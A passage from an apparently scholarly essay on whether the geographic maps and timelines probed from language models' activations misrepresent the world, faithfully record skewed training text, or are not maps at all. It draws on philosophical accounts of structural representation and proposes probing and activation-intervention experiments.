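A direct test would use many pairs of cities and compare a single model's recovered map with its answers. For each pair, researchers would ask which city is further north and record the probability of each answer. They would then fit

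$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \alpha + \beta\,(y_A - y_B) + \gamma\,(e_A - e_B) + \delta\,(c_A - c_B)$$

*P*(*A*) is the probability that the model picks city *A*, *y* is a city's true latitude, and *c* is the average latitude of the city's country. The error *e* is how far north of its true position the city appears on the recovered map, after correcting for the probe's shrinkage. The researchers would estimate α, β, γ and δ from the answers. The errors should come from probes fitted without the cities being tested.

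If γ is zero, the map's errors don't carry over to the answers. If γ equals β, the two terms combine into β times the difference in latitude on the recovered map, so the model answers as though that map were correct. The last term accounts for the model reasoning from countries, which would otherwise look like it was using a distorted map. Random mistakes by the probe would pull γ towards zero, so a low γ would be convincing only if the maps recovered by several probes had similar errors.

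A high γ could still arise because the training text distorted both the map and the answers. Researchers could check for this by adding the errors from a map based on static word embeddings as another predictor. If those errors predicted the answers just as well, the distortion might come from associations that many models learn, and the model might not be using its own map.

The next step would be to change the activations. For pairs of cities that the recovered map puts in the wrong order, researchers would change each city's activations just enough to correct its position on the map, then check whether the model's answer changed. They would also move correctly placed cities by the same amount in the wrong direction. Keeping the changes small would avoid the very large ones that may have caused the collapse in GPT-Neo. For comparison, researchers could make changes of the same size in directions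 that don't affect the probe's prediction.

Each test should include questions about other facts, such as a city's currency. If moving Toronto two degrees south in the model's internal map also made the model more likely to say that people there use US dollars, the change would have affected how the model represents Toronto's country as well as its position. The best pairs of cities would therefore be in the same state or province.

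The same design would work for timelines, with questions about which of two people died first. Researchers would compare pairs of people whose deaths were the same number of years apart but in different centuries, and check whether the model made mistakes on the specific pairs that its recovered timeline put too close together or in the wrong order. Li and colleagues' similarity ratings can't replace these questions, because the ratings have no correct answers.

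What counts as a mistake is also disputed. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) objects that Chen and colleagues scored GPT-Neo against the country's real geography, although its training only rewarded predicting text. If people often wrongly write that Reno is northeast of San Diego, a model that repeats this is doing what its training rewarded. Researchers could account for this by counting how often each direction appears in the training text of a model whose training text is public, such as OLMo 2.

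The comparison without interventions would take fairly little work. Gurnee and Tegmark have already recovered a map from Llama-2-70B, and Fulman and colleagues have tested a Llama-2-70B model on directions. Researchers could start by checking whether the map puts those same cities in the wrong order.

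## When a distorted map misrepresents the world

Even if a model's answers followed the errors on its recovered map, the model wouldn't necessarily be wrong about the Earth. A map can only be wrong about the thing it represents, and activations aren't labeled with what they represent. Philosophers have studied for decades what makes an internal state, mostly in brains, represent one thing rather than another, and several of their accounts use maps as the central example.

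### Shared structure

Swoyer (1991), in *Structural Representation and Surrogative Reasoning*, argues that many kinds of representation depend on a structure shared with the thing represented. This shared structure lets people draw conclusions about the thing by reasoning about its representation. For example, a driver can work out how far apart two towns are by measuring the gap between them on a road map.

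On a road map, distance stands for distance, but the relation doesn't have to be the same on both sides. O'Brien and Opie argued in 2004 that a brain could use some quite different relation among its own states, as long as the pattern of relations is preserved. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, defines a structural correspondence as a pairing *f* of internal states with things in the world for which

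$$V(v_i, v_j) \iff H(f(v_i), f(v_j))$$

Here *v*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ are internal states, and *H* is a relation between things in the world, such as "is within 100 km of". *V* is a relation that holds between two internal states exactly when their counterparts in the world stand in relation *H*.

This definition is far too easy to satisfy. If we pair ten pebbles with ten towns at random, and call two pebbles "linked" whenever their towns are within 100 km of each other, the pebbles correspond perfectly to the towns. This is true of all 3,628,800 possible pairings. Shea points out that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already corresponded in this sense to the towns and rivers of India before the Survey of India mapped them. The surveyors' achievement was to make distances on paper, which colonial officials could easily see, match distances on the ground, which mattered to their government.

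Shea therefore adds two requirements. The system's processing must respond systematically to the relation between its internal states, and the matching relation in the world must matter to the system's tasks. A correspondence that meets both requirements is exploitable. The system actually exploits it if it directly explains how the system succeeds at those tasks. The internal states represent the things they correspond to only if the system exploits the correspondence in this way.

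Shea's main example is the place cells in a rat's hippocampus. Cells for neighbouring locations tend to activate each other. When the rat is resting or about to move, the cells fire in sequences that match routes through its surroundings. Evidence suggests that rats use these sequences to choose short routes to food. The links between cells affect where the rat goes, and the distances between places affect how soon it eats, so Shea concludes that the links represent distances.

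Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, describe exploitation in causal terms. If researchers distorted a rat's internal map of a maze, the rat should get worse at finding food, in proportion to the distortion. They argue that the map's match with the maze matters, and not just the state of the brain, because the brain alone determines only what the rat does. Whether the rat succeeds also depends on the maze, so the same change to its internal map would do no harm if the maze had changed in the same way.

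They also explain how a map differs from a set of detectors. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room warms, so its shapes correspond to temperatures. Suppose an engineer rebuilt the strip so that its shape at 33°C looked more like its shape at 17°C than its shape at 34°C. The thermostat would still work if each shape switched the furnace correctly, but scrambling a map in this way would make it useless. As Artiga (2026) notes, many philosophers want criteria for representation that mere detectors don't meet.

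Stated more exactly, the no-map reading is that a model's later layers respond to each country's activation separately, so the model would work equally well wherever Portugal's activation lay in relation to Spain's. Even an internal quantity that changes smoothly with what it represents isn't enough to make a map. A honeybee's dance changes smoothly with the direction of the nectar, but the bees watching it act on one dance at a time, so Shea argues that the relations between dances play no part in guiding them. In a later reply to critics, Shea makes the same point about any internal quantity that simply rises with the quantity it represents.

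A direction in a model's activations along which latitude rises could be a code of this kind, closer to a set of thermometer readings than to a map. It might still represent latitude, because Shea also allows representation through correlation, and it might still be wrong about a particular town's latitude.

### How a map can be wrong

Millikan's *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes* (2021) says that Robert Cummins's book *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996) sets out to explain what cognitive error is. Cummins separated what a representation depicts from its target, which is whatever the system is using it to represent. A tourist who uses a map of Lisbon in Porto has an accurate picture of Lisbon, but the target is Porto. This distinction allows a map to be wrong. If a map were about whatever it matched best, no map could be wrong, and one that joined Madagascar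 to Africa would be a perfect map of some other planet.

Cummins also distinguished forced errors from unforced ones. An error is forced if the system has no internal state for the thing it needs to represent, and unforced if it has the right state but uses another. A model that places Athens, Georgia, in Greece probably makes an unforced error, since it has activations for other towns in Georgia. If a model's activations for 1605 and 1615 were identical, a mistake about which came first would be forced.

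A correspondence can also be roughly right. Shea suggests comparing, each time the system uses a pair of its states, the distance they stand for with the true one. In symbols, the total inaccuracy of a pairing *f* is

$$E(f) = \sum_k w_k\,\big|\,d_f(k) - d(k)\,\big|$$

where *k* runs over the occasions of use, *d*(*k*) is the true distance between the two places, *d*_f(*k*) is the distance that the internal states stand for under *f*, and *w*ₖ is the importance of the occasion. A place that rarely comes up adds almost nothing to the total. The system can therefore exploit a map successfully even though the map badly misplaces an obscure island.

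Gładziejewski and Miłkowski note that good maps are simplified, selective and even distorted, because extra detail takes time and resources to use. They expect a closer match between a map and what it represents to improve performance only up to a point, after which it may make performance worse.

### The argument for misrepresentation

On a structural account, the case for the misrepresentation reading goes like this:

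1. The model's activations for places correspond to the layout of the Earth.
2. The model exploits this correspondence.
3. The target of these activations is therefore the Earth.
4. The correspondence fails in some places.
5. So the model misrepresents those places.

The best-supported claim is that the activations correspond to the Earth's layout. Testing probes on held-out names rules out an arbitrary correspondence like that of the pebbles, because pairings made up one pebble at a time can't predict the next pebble's town. Someone who thinks the model has no map can reply that the probe adds the positions, but the order that Barenholtz found within countries supports at least a rough correspondence.

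The claim that the model exploits the correspondence is much weaker. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams divides it into two questions. The first, *causal sensitivity*, is whether the relation between internal states affects later processing. Differences in colour between neurons would fail this test even if someone could pair the shades with objects in the world, because nothing in the brain responds to the shades. The second, *success relevance*, is whether the match with the world helps to explain why the system succeeds. Distances between states in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids, but this wouldn't help to explain how the frog catches flies.

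Williams finds some evidence of causal sensitivity in a study of capital cities by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. When a model went from "Poland" to "Warsaw", some of its layers added a list of numbers to the activation. Adding the same list to the activations for China and Somalia produced "Beijing" and "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, but the result suggests that models sometimes use a consistent offset between activations.

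There is no comparable result for distance or direction on a recovered map. Van Adrichem and colleagues changed the tenses OLMo 2 used, but this doesn't qualify because a model can choose a tense by reading one year at a time, as the bees read one dance. There is also little evidence of success relevance. When Chen and colleagues moved cities on GPT-Neo's map towards their true positions, the model's answers barely improved. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's limit on useful accuracy could explain this, but that would mean the map's errors were barely harming GPT-Neo's performance on the task.

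If the model exploits a correspondence, it could be with patterns in text rather than with the Earth. Those patterns also correspond to the Earth's layout, so the activations could match the Earth only because they match the text. Shea requires that the correspondence *directly* explain success, which is meant to exclude such indirect matches.

Finding similar maps in many models doesn't show what the maps represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make this point about the claim that large models are converging on the structure of reality. Two models can arrange their activations in the same way even if neither arrangement represents the world itself, only something correlated with it. They also cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental matches. The map that Wu and colleagues recovered from all 17 of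 their models is therefore evidence that the models share a structure, but not of what that structure represents.

Parts of the recovered maps clearly don't match the world, but only mismatches that remain after correcting for shrinkage and an unbalanced list of names could be evidence of an error in the model itself.

The conclusion also needs the unstated premise that the activations represent positions precisely enough to be wrong. Shea argues that a representation is only as specific as its successful use requires. If a model's successful outputs have only ever required placing an island somewhere in the South Atlantic, its activation may represent only that, and a probe that puts the island 500 km off would not reveal an error in the representation. Typical errors on recovered maps are hundreds of kilometres, so the model may not represent positions precisely enough for many smaller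 distortions to count as errors.

Wrong answers don't by themselves show that a map misrepresents the world, because a system can misuse an accurate map. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, imagines holding a map of Toronto the wrong way round and reliably getting lost. The person plainly still has a map, which Yetman takes as a reason not to define representation by success. Shea could reply that people made and kept such maps because they usually lead to success. On either view, the person is misusing the map. GPT-4 may have made the same kind of mistake when it failed to give the direction from Portland to Toronto despite knowing both cities' coordinates.

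### What training counts as success

Something can succeed only if it has a task, and it isn't obvious that a language model has any task involving the Earth. In a thought experiment that Williams discusses, Bender and Koller imagine an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. It can send a plausible reply about coconuts without having encountered one. Structural accounts don't require direct contact with coconuts, but they do require that the match between the octopus's internal states and coconuts helps explain its success at something.

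Williams, following Shea, proposes looking at how the system acquired its habits. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, but the habit survived because many of those things were flies. A frog that catches a pellet has therefore failed, even though it did what frogs reliably do. For a language model, the relevant history is its training.

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text accurately, even when the text is false. Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, often for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. A second network learns their preferences, and its scores guide further training. Williams argues that this training can give a model the task of answering truthfully, because the truth of its past answers helped shape its habits.

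Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it. Most people keep writing that the capital is Warsaw, and so does a model trained before the change. That answer is wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict what people write. The same activations could therefore produce an error in a model trained on human feedback and a correct answer in one that has only been pretrained.

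Williams's standard applies differently to different models behind the best-known recovered maps. Gurnee and Tegmark trained only their probes on a dataset about places and events. Williams mistakenly says they trained Llama-2 and Pythia on it, which would have given the models a geographic task. The Llama-2 and Pythia models they used had only been pretrained, so by Williams's standard these models succeed when they predict probable text. The globe that jacob_drori recovered came from a version of Llama 3 with further training on following instructions and on human preferences, so its errors more plausibly count as errors about the Earth.

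A system's history is a good standard for its success because it lets us count consistent errors as errors. Shea imagines a guided missile that misrepresents its own location and reliably lands a kilometre north of its target. If success meant whatever a system reliably does, the missile's landings would count as successes, and a model that reliably misplaces an island would count as correct.

But human feedback rewards answers that people judge to be true, whether or not they are. In the weeks after Poland's change, raters would also have preferred "Warsaw", and raters who believe that Reno is northeast of San Diego would reward that mistake. The frog example offers a partial answer, since the standard can still be truth if raters mostly preferred true answers, and did so because they had checked. How far this holds depends on the raters and the subject.

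Another worry is that raters may never have seen a question about most islands, but Shea's account has a possible answer. A bee's dance can indicate a direction that no bee has danced before, because bees use the same system for every direction. Similarly, if feedback on questions about Lima and Lagos reinforced a general way of using the map, that feedback could also set the standard for islands that never came up. It couldn't do so if the model learned each answer separately.

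If history is the standard, identical activations could be wrong in one model and right in another, just as a street plan might be accurate for a film set and inaccurate for the real town that the set imitates. A perfect copy with no history, such as a set of weights produced by chance by a random number generator, is a harder case. Landau and Keren discuss the human version, Swampman, an exact double of a person created by lightning. Shea accepts that the internal states of a simple system created this way would at first represent nothing, but would begin to once it started learning from its surroundings. Someone who finds that implausible for a working language model has a reason to reject history as the standard.

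Training history also can't determine by itself what a model's map is supposed to represent. Williams notes that a purely pretrained model might represent real geography as a step towards predicting text. To continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography, for instance, it might start from the facts and then adjust its answer away from them. A distortion in that map could be an error about the Earth even though the model was trained to predict words. Training history determines what counts as success, but researchers still have to find out how the model achieves it.

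### A misplaced island

Saint Helena is an island in the South Atlantic, about 16 degrees south of the equator. Suppose several probes, after correction for shrinkage, put it 1,000 km too far north. The model's map would place the island north of Luanda, the capital of Angola, although it is about 800 km further south. We could then ask the model which of the two is further north.

If the model wrongly answers "Saint Helena", and moving the island's activation to the correct latitude fixes the answer, the argument for misrepresentation is fairly strong. The model's processing responds to the relation between the two positions, and it succeeds more often when that relation better matches the Earth. The model could also have represented the island's latitude correctly, since it has no trouble placing other towns 16 degrees south. If the model gives the right answer, and keeps giving it wherever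 researchers move the island, then it probably relies on something else, such as a remembered sentence. The island would still be misplaced in the activations, but that would not be a mistake that the model makes.

Williams's distinction between kinds of training matters less for Saint Helena than for Warsaw. There is no widespread myth about the island's latitude, and most texts that state it are correct. A model that places the island too far north would therefore tend to predict statements that are both false and improbable, so it would do worse by either standard. The two standards give different results mainly where many people write the same falsehood. Even so, the pretrained model might be failing to represent the text correctly, rather than the Earth.

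### A compressed century

A compressed timeline is harder to judge, because a map can have an uneven scale without being wrong. The Mercator projection stretches the world by 1/cos φ at latitude φ, so at 60 degrees north everything appears twice as wide and twice as tall as at the equator. Greenland looks about as big as Africa, although Africa is roughly 14 times larger. Readers will misjudge sizes only if they assume the scale is the same everywhere. Sailors used the projection because a course with a constant compass bearing is a straight line on it.

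A logarithmic timeline is likewise only a projection if the model's later layers undo the logarithm. It causes errors if those layers convert distance to years at the same rate everywhere. On Li and colleagues' reference scale, applying the rate that is correct for 2005 to 2015 would place 1605 and 1615 about four months apart.

We can't tell from the timeline alone which of these is happening. Shea faces the same problem with rats, because many scales could relate the timing of place cells to distance. The solution is to choose the scale that best explains the animal's success, and to accept that several similar scales may explain it equally well.

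Shea applies this reasoning to an example from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke. A creature seems to represent a predator as 20 feet away when it is really 30 feet away, and the creature runs faster as a result, which helps it survive. If the creature uses that internal state only for running away, Shea thinks the state means "30 feet", so there is no error. A second use, such as aiming a stone at a target 20 feet away, could give the state a different meaning and so make an error possible.

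A timeline that a model uses only to choose between "was" and "will be" has to separate past from future, and one that it uses to decide who died first has to keep dates in order. Compressing the seventeenth century on the timeline interferes with neither use, so there would be no reason to say that the model misrepresents the century's length. The model could misrepresent that length only if it also used the timeline to work out how much time had passed.

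Researchers could test this by asking a model how many years separate pairs of events, without giving the dates. If the model corrects for the compression, its answers should be less precise for remote centuries, but too long about as often as too short. If it treats equal distances on its internal timeline as equal numbers of years, it should consistently underestimate remote gaps. The test would work only if the model wasn't recalling both dates and subtracting them, so researchers would also need to shift the events' positions on that timeline and check that the answers changed.

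The comparison with map projections has limits. With a complicated enough formula, any distortion could count as a projection, even one with a special bulge around Saint Helena, and correspondence would be as easy to find as it was for the pebbles. Shea's requirement of systematic processing rules this out unless the later layers apply a special correction to that one island. A projection also has to be reversible, and the timeline isn't if noise makes 1605 and 1615 impossible to tell apart. The timeline may then be too coarse to represent the gap, just as a world map that leaves out a village isn't wrong about where the village is. The model makes a mistake only if it then treats the two years as the same.

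The model's training matters more for the seventeenth century than for the island. If compressing the century helps a pretrained model predict typical text, stretching it to its proper length could make those predictions worse, which would be evidence that the model doesn't use an evenly spaced timeline. If further training rewarded correct answers about every century equally, the same change could improve the model's answers, and the compression would start to look like a mistake.

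## Whether the map is accurate about text instead

A skewed map looks wrong next to an atlas, but an atlas may be the wrong thing to compare it with. The argument for the text-mirror reading goes like this:

1. The shape of the map follows from the statistics of the training text.
2. Pretraining corrects a model only when its predictions don't match the text.
3. So the job of the model's internal states is to track text.
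4. A state whose job is to track text is accurate when it tracks text.
5. A skewed map of the world may therefore be a correct record of skewed text.

### What caused a distortion and what the map is about

This argument is about what the model's internal states represent and what would make them wrong. The claim that skewed text caused the distortions is weaker, and all three readings can accept it, so tracing a distortion to the text doesn't favour any of them. Skewed text could have given the model a false picture of the Earth, or it could have left the model with detailed labels for some regions and vague ones for others, which the probe then turned into a patchy map.

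To see what the stronger claim adds, write the position of place *i* on the model's map, after correction for the probe's own effects, as

$$m_i = p_i + t_i + u_i$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the true position, *t*ᵢ is how far the text's statistics depart from it, and *u*ᵢ is how far the model departs from the text. The model's error is *t*ᵢ + *u*ᵢ on the misrepresentation reading, but only *u*ᵢ on the text-mirror reading.

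Suppose the text's statistics place Lima 300 km too far east and the model places it 350 km too far east. The model is off by 350 km about the Earth but only 50 km about the text. If the model instead places Lima 100 km too far east, its error about the Earth falls to 100 km, but its error about the text rises to 200 km. So under the text-mirror reading, a model can still make mistakes, and placing a city closer to its true location than the text does can be one of them.

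There is good evidence that text shapes the map's general form, which Karkada and colleagues derived from co-occurrence. The evidence that text shapes particular distortions is weaker. No published study appears to show, place by place, that a model's map has the same errors as a map built from its own training text.

### People learn from skewed sources too

Many seventeenth-century European maps showed California as an island. Someone who learned geography from one of them had a false belief about California, not a true belief about the map. So a belief learned from a skewed source isn't necessarily about that source.

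Most people never check most of their geography by going to see for themselves, and their unchecked beliefs can still be wrong about the world. This counts against one possible defense of the text-mirror reading, which is that the person could have sailed to California and found out, whereas only more text can correct a pretrained model.

The text is about places, which also seems to count against the text-mirror reading. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, describes an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen that the words in a language model's inputs have a history of use, so the inputs are more than strings of characters. "Lima" refers to a particular city because people have long used it for that city. If a model writes that Lima is north of Quito, its sentence is a false claim about those two cities.

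This shows what the model's sentences are about, but not what its activations are about. A photocopier can print a false sentence about Lima even though nothing inside the machine represents Lima. Rhee makes the related point that a word's history doesn't explain what kind of internal organisation lets the word's reference guide a model's behaviour. A model could therefore give a false answer about the Earth from an accurate internal record of text.

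### What training on text rewards

The weakest step in the argument is inferring the purpose of a model's internal states from how pretraining corrects the model. Pretraining scores only the model's predictions and shapes the internal states indirectly, by keeping whatever improves those predictions.

A language model might predict text better by tracking the things that the text describes. Similarly, a barometer would help someone predict what tomorrow's newspaper will say about the weather, even though it measures air pressure and not anything about the newspaper.

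Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, propose two conditions for an internal state to represent something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing. Evolution, learning or training must also have favoured the state because it carries that information. Neurons in an early visual area of the brain meet both conditions for edges. Because evolution favoured them for detecting edges, they misrepresent the scene if they fire when no edge is there.

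Language models can meet the information condition indirectly, because people who live in the world wrote the text. In a 2026 summary of the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that people also learn about quarks and ancient cities through books and testimony, though they consider a language model's complete dependence on such sources a substantial difference. Williams doubts that the link is reliable, since people often write about things that are absent, false or fictional. This is less of a problem for maps, because text written in Oslo can still carry information about where Lima lies in relation to Quito.

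The condition about training is harder to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main case is a model with further training that rewards factual accuracy. They suggest more tentatively that text prediction alone may be enough in tightly constrained domains such as board games, where tracking the board helps a model predict the next legal move. Geography is less constrained than a record of legal moves, which always follows the rules of the game. Text about places includes mistakes and fiction, so following the real Earth will sometimes make a model's predictions worse.

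Cojocariu (2026) criticizes this account in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*. The paper agrees that the central question is how internal states connect to things in the world, but argues that it remains unanswered.

A thought experiment in *The Vector Grounding Problem* also challenges the text-mirror argument, though the paper uses it for another purpose. In it, implants record everything that millions of people sense and do, and a neural network learns from the recordings to predict the next few seconds. Coelho Mollo and Millière use this network to show that rich sensory data doesn't by itself connect a system to the world, because the network, like a language model, only receives data that people produced.

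But if correcting a model against text makes its states about text, then correcting this network against recordings should make its states about recordings, even when they track a cup sliding off a table. Anyone who accepts that has to explain why human brain states aren't just about nerve signals, which are all the brain receives. The natural answer is that evolution favoured brain states that helped people find food and avoid falls. That answer relies on what the states did for people, not on the kind of signal the brain receives.

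### The octopus and its map

The best-known argument that text alone can't connect a model to the world comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what its speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. They argue that a system given only the language has no way to learn this relation.

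Once their octopus can imitate the telegraph messages between two stranded people, A and B, it cuts the cable and takes B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!" without being caught, because B often said such things. But it can't help when a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of sticks.

Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 the bear question and got a useless reply. Today's models answer such questions easily, so that part of the prediction no longer holds. But it doesn't affect their main argument, which is that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut if it saw one, however many messages it had read.

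The octopus could still have a map. If A often mentions walking from the spring to the cave and from the cave to the beach, the octopus could work out how the three are arranged. In Bender and Koller's view, nothing in the messages would connect the points on this map to the actual places.

One reply is that the arrangement itself can supply the connection. Williams attributes this reply to Søgaard, who helped recover the early maps from BERT. Software can match the words of two languages without a dictionary by laying one set of word embeddings over the other so that the distances agree as closely as possible. Someone could lay the octopus's map over the island in the same way and see which point is the cave. If so, the messages contained enough information to settle what "cave" refers to.

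Bender and Koller anticipated the example of translation. They say that if systems trained without a dictionary or paired sentences became as accurate as systems trained on paired sentences, it would show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding meaning.

The matching also needs an irregular shape. Twelve evenly spaced months on a circle can be rotated or reflected onto themselves in 24 ways, so the circle alone can't show which point is January. Cities are spread unevenly over the Earth, so a good map of them should have one best fit, even with some distortion.

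Even a perfect match with the Earth would not refute the text-mirror reading, because an accurate map of the text would also fit the Earth fairly well. Text can produce a map even when it describes no real territory, as the map recovered from Tolkien's novels shows.

### What counts as accurate about text

Middle-earth also shows that the text-mirror reading is ambiguous. A model could track how often words appear together or what the text says is true. A map that put Mordor next to the Shire would be wrong about the story, even if the two names often appeared on the same page.

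Statements in non-fiction about where places are tend to be correct. A large model's training text probably includes many statements that Réunion, a French island in the Indian Ocean, lies east of Madagascar. To predict those sentences, the model has to produce "Madagascar" at the right point in them. If frequent mentions of France pulled Réunion towards Europe on the model's map, the map would reflect how often the two names appear together but contradict the statements about Réunion's location. Pretraining rewards predicting both the statements and how often names appear together, so it doesn't make the frequencies the standard for the map's accuracy.

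Even word counts depend on the text and the counting method. Louwerse and Zwaan got three different maps from three newspapers, and counting within sentences gives different results from counting within paragraphs. Someone free to choose both the text and the method could probably find a statistic that fits almost any map, so defenders of the text-mirror reading would need to name the statistic before they look at the model's map.

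The months kept their circle after Karkada and colleagues erased their direct co-occurrences, which suggests that a hidden variable, the season, affects many words at once. They expect geography to work similarly, but they ran the deletion only for months. Even if a hidden variable does affect place names, it need not be location, so the experiment doesn't establish that the map follows the Earth rather than the text. French laws and official statistics list Réunion with Guadeloupe and Martinique, which are in the Caribbean, because all three are overseas departments of France. The variable could therefore be partly about government.

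The comparison with static word embeddings doesn't settle the question either. Barenholtz concludes that this comparison can't fully distinguish richer word associations from a different kind of structure.

The text-mirror reading also depends on showing that the model represents text at all. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, distinguishes a state that merely compresses patterns in data from one that a system uses because of what it is about. The second kind can be wrong by the system's own standards, not just an observer's. If a model's map is only a compressed pattern, it is neither a correct record of text nor a false picture of the Earth. The text-mirror reading therefore needs evidence that the model uses the map's match with text, and the misrepresentation reading needs the same kind of evidence for the Earth.

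### Where Réunion belongs

To find out whether a model's map reflects physical distance or associations in text, researchers need places where the two differ. Réunion is a good candidate. Its capital, Saint-Denis, is about 860 km from Antananarivo, the capital of Madagascar, and about 9,400 km from Paris. But the island uses the euro, its people vote in French elections, and its official documents are in French.

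A simple formula shows how the text could place it. Suppose that two cities appear together more often than chance by a factor of

$$R_{ij} = 1 + e^{-d_{ij}/\sigma} + c\,s_{ij}$$

where *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between them, σ is 1,000 km, and *s*ᵢⱼ is 1 if they belong to the same country and 0 otherwise. The constant *c* is the strength of the political tie. For Saint-Denis and Antananarivo, the factor is about 1.42. For Saint-Denis and Paris, distance adds almost nothing, so the factor is about 1 + *c*. If *c* is more than 0.42, the text links Saint-Denis more closely to Paris than to its neighbour. These numbers are only illustrative, and real values would have to come from counts in a model's training text.

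Réunion's true latitude is 21° S. Suppose a map built from such counts puts it at 3° S, and the map recovered from the model puts it at 12° S. The model's position is 9° from each, so it alone doesn't show whether the model has a poor map of the Earth or a poor record of the text.

### Fitting the activations to the world or to the text

Williams proposes a way to tell these apart. Researchers would change the activations at one layer to match the world more closely and, separately, to match the text's statistics more closely. The change that improves the model's performance more shows which correspondence the model exploits. Williams's examples are countries whose best-known city isn't the capital. The text may link Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja.

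For Réunion, researchers would move the activation 9 degrees south on the recovered map in one version and 9 degrees north in the other. They would then let the remaining layers run on real passages about the island. For a model that has only been pretrained, the score would be the average loss *L* on the words that actually follow:

$$D = L_{\text{text}} - L_{\text{world}}$$

*L*_text is the loss after the move towards the text's position, and *L*_world is the loss after the move towards the true one. A positive *D* means the model predicts text better when Réunion is moved towards its true position, which would be evidence that the model uses a map of the Earth as a step towards predicting text. A negative *D* would favour the text-mirror reading. For a model trained further to give truthful answers, Williams would score the truth of its answers instead, and the result could differ.

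Passages about cyclones and neighbouring islands would favour the true position, while passages about elections and the euro would favour the move towards France. Williams asks for better performance "across the range of relevant contexts", so the passages should be a representative sample of writing about the island. Reporting a separate score for each subject would also help show whether a move had changed more than the island's location.

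Both moves might make the predictions worse, because pretraining has adjusted the later layers to the positions that the earlier layers normally produce, especially for places that the text mentions often. Researchers could then compare the damage, since, as Williams notes, weakening the correspondence that the model exploits should do more harm than weakening the other. This comparison would require places where the two correspondences can vary separately. Réunion's latitude doesn't allow that in this example, because every step towards one target is a step away from the other. Predictions about rarely mentioned places would also have more room to improve.

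Searching through the layers for one that fits the world better than the text can also produce a false positive. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers. If each had an independent 5% chance of fitting the world better by luck, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real figure would be lower, but researchers should still choose the layer with one set of places and test it on another.

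### What each reading predicts

Testing Réunion alone can't separate all three readings, because its association with France in text may be the same thing as a country label. A model with no map could show the same effects if moving the activation north strengthened its label for France. So the test also needs places that text links to somewhere distant for reasons other than government. Macau may be one, since writers often compare its casinos with those of Las Vegas.

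The table shows which move each reading expects to help more, or to harm less.

| Reading | Réunion | Macau |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | Towards Madagascar | Towards Hong Kong |
| Text-mirror | Towards France | Towards Las Vegas |
| No-map | Depends on which country label the move strengthens | No consistent difference |

A large study would use many places of both kinds, such as the Falkland Islands, French Guiana and Guam for political ties. It would also need random changes of the same size for comparison.

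Nobody appears to have published this test. Chen and colleagues came closest when they moved cities on GPT-Neo's map towards or away from their true positions, but they never moved them towards the positions that text statistics would give. Their result suggests that location affects GPT-Neo's answers, but a map that reflected text statistics could have produced the same result, because moving a city far from its true position would usually also move it far from the position those statistics would give.

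Researchers could start with a model whose training text is public, such as OLMo 2, and build the text's map from the same documents the model learned from. Before changing any activations, they could check whether the two maps have errors in the same places and directions. A close match would support the claim that skewed text caused the distortions, but researchers would still need to change the activations to find out whether the model's map is about text or the Earth.
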